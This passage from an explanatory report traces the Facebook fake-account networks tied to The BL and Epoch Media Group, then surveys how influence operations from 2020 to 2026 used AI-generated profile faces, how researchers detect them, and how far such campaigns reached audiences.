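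Tucker was more interested in how Facebook would handle the same tactics in a wholly domestic operation, which he was sure would appear during the 2020 campaign. More than half of the networks Facebook removed in July 2020 targeted audiences in their own countries. One was American, and Facebook linked it to the political operative Roger Stone and his associates.

### The Lion and Truthmedia

The December ban stopped people from sharing links to TheBL.com on Facebook, but the website stayed online because Facebook did not control it. On 5 July 2020 someone registered TheLionTimes.com for a site called The Lion, which had an empty "About us" page and named no authors. Snopes found all of The Lion's stories on TheBL.com as well, where they had bylines. Replacing "theliontimes" with "thebl" in a story's web address usually brought up the original.

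The two versions also had the same timestamp and the same post number, even for stories older than The Lion. A website's database assigns a post number to each item, and a plagiarist might copy text and dates but would have little reason to reproduce these numbers. Snopes took the matching numbers as a sign that both sites drew on one database. The match is much firmer evidence of common control than shared former employers.

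The copy worked for about a month. A story from its third day got more than 93,000 interactions on Facebook, including over 14,000 shares, mostly through groups devoted to Trump or to conspiracy theories. Snopes asked Facebook about the site on 4 August, and the next day Facebook blocked its links too. A Facebook spokesperson replied to Snopes only by citing the company's policy of watching for banned networks that try to return. The BL did not comment. Its original website was still online that August, but its later history is unclear.

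Facebook had meanwhile removed another network on 31 July, made up of 303 Facebook accounts, 181 Pages, 44 groups and 31 Instagram accounts. Its operators worked from the US, Vietnam, Taiwan, Germany and many other places. Facebook linked it to Truthmedia, which it called "a digital media outlet" and banned. Graphika's *Truth Media, Fake Profiles* (2020) describes a brand that published in Chinese, English, Vietnamese and other languages and promised readers "the light of truth". About two million accounts followed the network, a small fraction of The BL's following. Its posts mainly attacked the Chinese government, and some praised Trump as China's best hope against the Communist Party.

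In its report, Facebook said only that the investigation had found "some links to the network we removed in December 2019", and it did not mention Epoch Media Group. Snopes (2020) went much further and said that Facebook had identified a company that The Epoch Times, The BL and others employed to supply fake personas. Such a finding would have been the clearest evidence yet of the group's involvement, but the passage that Snopes quoted in support does not say that anyone hired Truthmedia or that Truthmedia supplied accounts to others.

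Facebook later told Roose its investigators had found that Truthmedia "showed some links to on-platform activity by Epoch Media Group and NTD". Facebook named the group this time, but "some links" could again mean anything from a shared administrator to joint planning. The Epoch Times denied any involvement.

### The New York Times investigation

Roose's October 2020 article adds to the case through its reporting on Vu, though it does not name The BL. The former employee who described the fake accounts at Epoch Times Vietnam also told Roose that Vu's team filled the outlet's Pages with viral videos and pro-Trump material, some of it copied word for word from other sites, and used automated software to generate fake likes and shares. In an April 2017 email to its American staff, which Roose obtained, the leadership of The Epoch Times called the Vietnamese experiment a "remarkable success".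 According to the email, the Vietnamese team would help Epoch Media Group build its own Facebook presence, and dozens of new Pages appeared that year.

So the group's leaders admired the work of the man who later ran The BL. The email does not show that they knew about the fake accounts, and it predates most of those used for The BL by two years. It may even support the group's explanation for the administrator lists, since people who helped set up Pages in 2017 could easily have kept their access.

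The Epoch Times told Roose that its methods "were different from DKN", the Vietnamese edition. It said it had relied on Facebook's promotional tools and had cut ties with Vu in 2018. The day after the article appeared online, The Epoch Times (2020) published a longer rebuttal. It denied having used bots or fake accounts and accused Roose of relying on disgruntled former employees, leaving out favorable comments from the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, and mocking the paper on Twitter before reporting on it.

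The rebuttal also objected to Roose's account of America Daily, a right-wing site that Nania, The BL's other director, had helped to start. The Epoch Times said that Nania had helped start the site after leaving the paper, and that it could not be held responsible for what a former employee did elsewhere. Gregory had said much the same about The BL. This defense is reasonable in any single case, but less convincing when the same few people keep reappearing.

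In July 2026 The Epoch Times' former chief financial officer, Weidong Guan, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a scheme to launder at least $67 million, and the court set sentencing for 4 December, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The case is not evidence about The BL, and prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said the crime did not relate to The Epoch Times' newsgathering.

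## Generated faces in later influence operations, 2020 to 2026

By September 2020, generated portraits had appeared in two pro-China networks, and in 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, found them in most of the networks it removed. By then, sales firms were also using them. Operators have since moved to newer kinds of image generator, and most of the 2019 tests fail on the images these produce.

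### Two networks in 2020

Spamouflage is a pro-China network that floods social media with identical videos and posts, often from hijacked accounts. It began in the summer of 2019 by attacking the Hong Kong protesters in Chinese, and added English-language videos about American politics in June 2020. That August, Nimmo, François and colleagues reported in *Spamouflage Goes to America* that clusters of its YouTube and Twitter accounts used AI-generated profile pictures, which was new for the network. They saw no sign that real users engaged with the posts. One typical YouTube channel, "Malcolm Daly", had two full-length films from 2016, probably posted by an earlier owner, with more than 150,000 views. Its 38 videos from 2020 had 472 views in total.

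On 22 September 2020 Facebook announced the removal of a second network, which it traced to individuals in the Chinese province of Fujian. Facebook's *September 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) lists 155 accounts, 11 Pages, nine groups and six Instagram accounts, focused mostly on the Philippines and the South China Sea. Graphika suspected that 12 of the profile pictures were generated, according to The Next Web's *Facebook removes Chinese network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces* (2020). Its analysts checked whether the eyes lined up, and they also suspected that the operators had cropped some pictures and put stickers on others to disguise them. If so, operators were already trying to evade detection nine months after the takedown of The BL.

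This network found an audience, but its fake Americans contributed little to it. In *Operation Naval Gazing*, Nimmo, Eib and Ronzaud (2020) counted around 57,000 and 40,000 followers for two Pages about the Philippines. A group for supporters of Pete Buttigieg, a former US presidential candidate, had two members, both run by the operation.

Spamouflage's operators later created more detailed personas. In 2024 they ran an outlet called the Harlan Report, whose X account posed first as a veteran in New York, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter with a face that was probably AI-generated, and finally as a Republican influencer in Florida. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), a Graphika report, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy show that the narrator of one of the network's videos has the same face. One of the outlet's posts, mocking President Biden, got 1.5 million views, according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online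 network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024). The network was still active in April 2026, when its targets included an election among exiled Tibetans, according to DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026).

### Pasted faces and fake salespeople

In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found more elaborate pictures in an operation they named Unheard Voice. Graphika's *Portrait Mode* explains that the operators had pasted generated faces onto photographs of real bodies and set them against unrelated backgrounds. One persona in the Middle East had a body from a 2012 blog post about business fashion and a backdrop from the University of Baghdad's website. The analysts first had to suspect the picture, in which a water bottle reflected a strong light that appeared nowhere else. They then had to trace the body and backdrop separately,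 and found both originals through reverse image search.

Graphika cropped the picture around the face and laid four GAN portraits on top. The eyes matched almost exactly. This is weaker evidence than the same match in an untouched picture, because moving and resizing a level face can put its eyes on almost any two points at the same height. The mouth and other features have to line up as well. Graphika acknowledged that such editing lowered its confidence, but also considered that the same operators had used ordinary GAN faces elsewhere. It judged the collages too laborious for a large operation.

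Meta (2022) linked what was probably the same operation to "individuals associated with the US military". The network it described was active in the Middle East and Central Asia, and Meta found likely GAN-generated portraits on some of the accounts.

Generated faces also had commercial users. *This salesperson does not exist* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022) began with a LinkedIn message that one of the researchers received in December 2021. The sender, "Keenan Ramsey", claimed to work for the communications company RingCentral and had a photo showing an earring in only one ear. The researchers found the identical face, with a different background, on a website that offers generated portraits. Researchers can therefore sometimes trace a generated face to its source if the operator picked it from a public catalog.

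RingCentral had no record of Ramsey, but one of its real employees followed up on the message days later, so the profile was doing actual sales work, whether or not the company knew. Goldstein and DiResta then used LinkedIn's recommendations and companies' staff pages to find more such profiles. They stopped at 1,003 because they felt they had enough proof. Those profiles named at least 63 current employers. Outside firms that find potential customers for other companies had created some of them. Extra profiles may have appealed partly because they can get around a limit on how many messages each account may send.

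### How common the faces were

The figure of more than two-thirds that NPR reported for 2022 comes from *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022). Nimmo had by then moved from Graphika to Meta. The figure is the share of networks in which some accounts probably had GAN portraits, so it does not show how many accounts did. The Fujian network, with about a dozen such pictures among 155 accounts, would therefore count as much as a network in which every account had a generated face.

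Nimmo and Agranovich thought operators might be using the faces to evade outside investigators, but wrote that the faces did not help anyone evade Meta. Gleicher had made a stronger claim in 2019, that generated portraits made detection more likely.

Generated faces were rare on Twitter as a whole. Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of 254,275 users on 1 June 2023 from a feed that supplied 1 percent of all live tweets. Two inspectors both thought that 113 of the users' pictures were at least likely to be GAN faces, including 54 that both thought highly likely. The share of users with such faces was therefore between 0.021 and 0.044 percent. Yang and colleagues applied this range to an earlier count of about 40 million users active on a single day and estimated that 8,537 to 17,864 such accounts were active daily.

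Yang and colleagues call this estimate a lower bound because their test misses some generated faces and their inspection was strict. However, their sampling may have inflated the estimate. A sample of tweets is more likely to include accounts that post often, and many fake accounts post automatically, so the share among all users could be lower than in the sample. A separate study that they cite used different methods and found a share of 0.052 percent, which supports at least the order of magnitude.

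Most of the fake accounts the researchers examined more closely had far smaller audiences than The BL. Of the 1,420 accounts they had collected separately, 1,066 belonged to one group that reposted the same set of users, including Elon Musk and an anime company, for no obvious reason. These accounts averaged about ten followers each. Another 246 replied to strangers with fake screenshots of Musk's posts that led to scam websites.

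### What changed after GANs

Diffusion models, which power tools such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, work differently from GANs. During training, engineers add random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. The user can ask for a particular person in front of the Eiffel Tower, then change or remove the person's glasses.

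This process does not keep the eyes at two fixed points, so the alignment test no longer works. Yang and colleagues cite early research suggesting that automated techniques for detecting GAN pictures also fail on diffusion pictures. In May 2025 DFRLab published a comparison of what can still be seen by eye, using portraits from real campaigns and others it had generated.

| Feature | GAN portrait | Portrait from a newer generator |
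|---|---|---|
| Position of the eyes | Nearly fixed, unless someone edited the picture | Depends on the pose and framing requested |
| Glasses | Often mismatched | Can be symmetrical |
| Background | Often distorted | Believable, though often blurred and generic |
| Clothes | Strange collars and textures | Mostly sound, with errors in repeating patterns |
| Hands and lettering | Seldom in the picture | Sometimes wrong, but improving |
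| Skin and lighting | Closer to an ordinary snapshot | Often too smooth, with studio lighting |

DFRLab did not measure how often people who use these cues are right. Many professional headshots also have smooth skin and studio lighting, so an inspector who relied on those cues would accuse real people of being fake. Errors in hands and lettering were already becoming rarer when DFRLab wrote, and it noted that ChatGPT-4o had begun to fix misspelled text.

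Comparing accounts with each other may be more productive. In early 2024 DFRLab and other researchers studied a pro-Israel campaign on X that Meta and OpenAI later attributed to the Israeli marketing firm STOIC. More than 100 of its accounts had portraits from diffusion models, while another of the network's campaigns used GAN faces. Several of the men in the diffusion portraits appeared on more than one account with slight variations. DFRLab suspected that the portraits came from Midjourney, which produces four pictures at a time. Where it had found fewer than four versions of a man, it reasoned that the others might be on accounts nobody had identified, but the operators may equally have left them unused.

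A network that promoted the president of the COP28 climate summit in 2023 was recognizable in a similar way, from a series of images of women posed in front of landmarks in nearly the same composition. Exact copies of stock photos had linked some of The BL's accounts in 2019, but a search for copies would miss the COP28 network's variations, so someone has to notice the resemblance. Less careful operators left the watermark of the image generator DALL-E 2 in the corner of the portraits on three fake accounts that promoted a pro-Kremlin party in Moldova.

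### What platforms look for now

Generated profile photos remain prevalent, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026). Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence network in the report. That count includes AI-written text, graphics and video, so it does not show a rise from the earlier two-thirds figure, which covered only generated faces. One Iranian network aimed at Nigeria and South Africa had polished AI graphics but used pictures of local people for its profiles.

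Operators who generate faces now often fabricate other evidence that the person exists, such as videos and academic papers. A Russian network invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", supposedly based in Israel, and staffed it with analysts and former officials who did not exist. These people had generated portraits and appeared in videos, speaking to the camera. The operators also placed papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. After the network had spent about $6,400 on advertising, its Pages had around 200 followers and its Instagram accounts around 200 more, or $16 or more per follower.

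Meta says it still finds such networks through behavior, technical traces and connections between accounts, as Facebook said it found The BL's in 2019. This doesn't show how many networks it misses. Meta also doesn't find all of them alone, since information from OpenAI led it to the Burke Institute.

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to produce, which social media platforms cannot. Nimmo, now a principal investigator at OpenAI, told Scripps News in October 2025 that threat actors were using "new tools to do the same old job". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had produced comments and cartoons for fake accounts on X. One group had also asked ChatGPT to polish its internal reports, which recommended creating believable personas with a daily life,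 keeping backup accounts, and separating accounts enough to keep Facebook from noticing the coordination. The last two are attempts to defeat the behavioral detection Meta depends on, and more realistic profile pictures would not help with either.

### Do these operations reach people?

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations that used AI and found that it had made them faster and larger, but not more convincing. They concluded from visible engagement that the operations' ability to reach real audiences "remains limited". OpenAI came to a similar view of its two Chinese cases. Most of the posts it found had little or no engagement, and it put the campaign that had also attacked OpenAI in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, for activity that stays on one platform. OpenAI had a reason to exaggerate the threat because it was a target, which makes the low rating more believable,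 but it also benefits if misuse of its models looks harmless.

By contrast, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, from March 2026, identified 26 channels with a combined total of more than 1.8 billion views and 1,965,892 subscribers. The channels mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events, such as the destruction of a port in Mykolaiv. Software wrote and narrated much of the material, and five channels had generated news anchors behind digital desks.

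The view total covers the whole life of each channel, and the oldest dates from 2007. DFRLab thought the operators might have repurposed the older channels in 2025, in which case some of the views belong to earlier, unrelated videos. One channel accounts for more than a billion views, and the other 25 together have less than a billion. DFRLab saw ads on the videos but did not establish who ran the network or whether it earned advertising revenue. The network may be a business that makes money from war news, whereas most of Graphika's cases were operations with a political purpose.

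The two reports also used different measures. DFRLab counted views, while Graphika looked for likes, comments and shares from people outside the operation. One of Graphika's cases, Shadow Play, was a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Graphika counted this as a failure to gain organic engagement. By that standard, DFRLab's channels could have failed even with billions of views.

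So the findings do not contradict each other, but Graphika's standard may be too strict. Many people watch a video without commenting, and a false report can still mislead them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy themselves mention that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, judged the Russian operation CopyCop to have very high visibility, even though its posts received minimal engagement. View counts can also overstate an operation's reach, since operators can inflate them with automated accounts.

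Meta's recent cases fall in between. About 79,400 accounts followed an Iranian network that posted American political memes on Instagram, and a Meta spokesperson described its engagement as "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The network's operators wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, without success. An Israeli influence-for-hire network had about 248,000 followers on Instagram, but some may have been automated accounts it ran to boost its main ones.

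None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their mind or whether a generated face made a difference. YouTube could clarify the largest figure by publishing how many different people watched the 26 channels, for how long, and how many of the views came before 2025.
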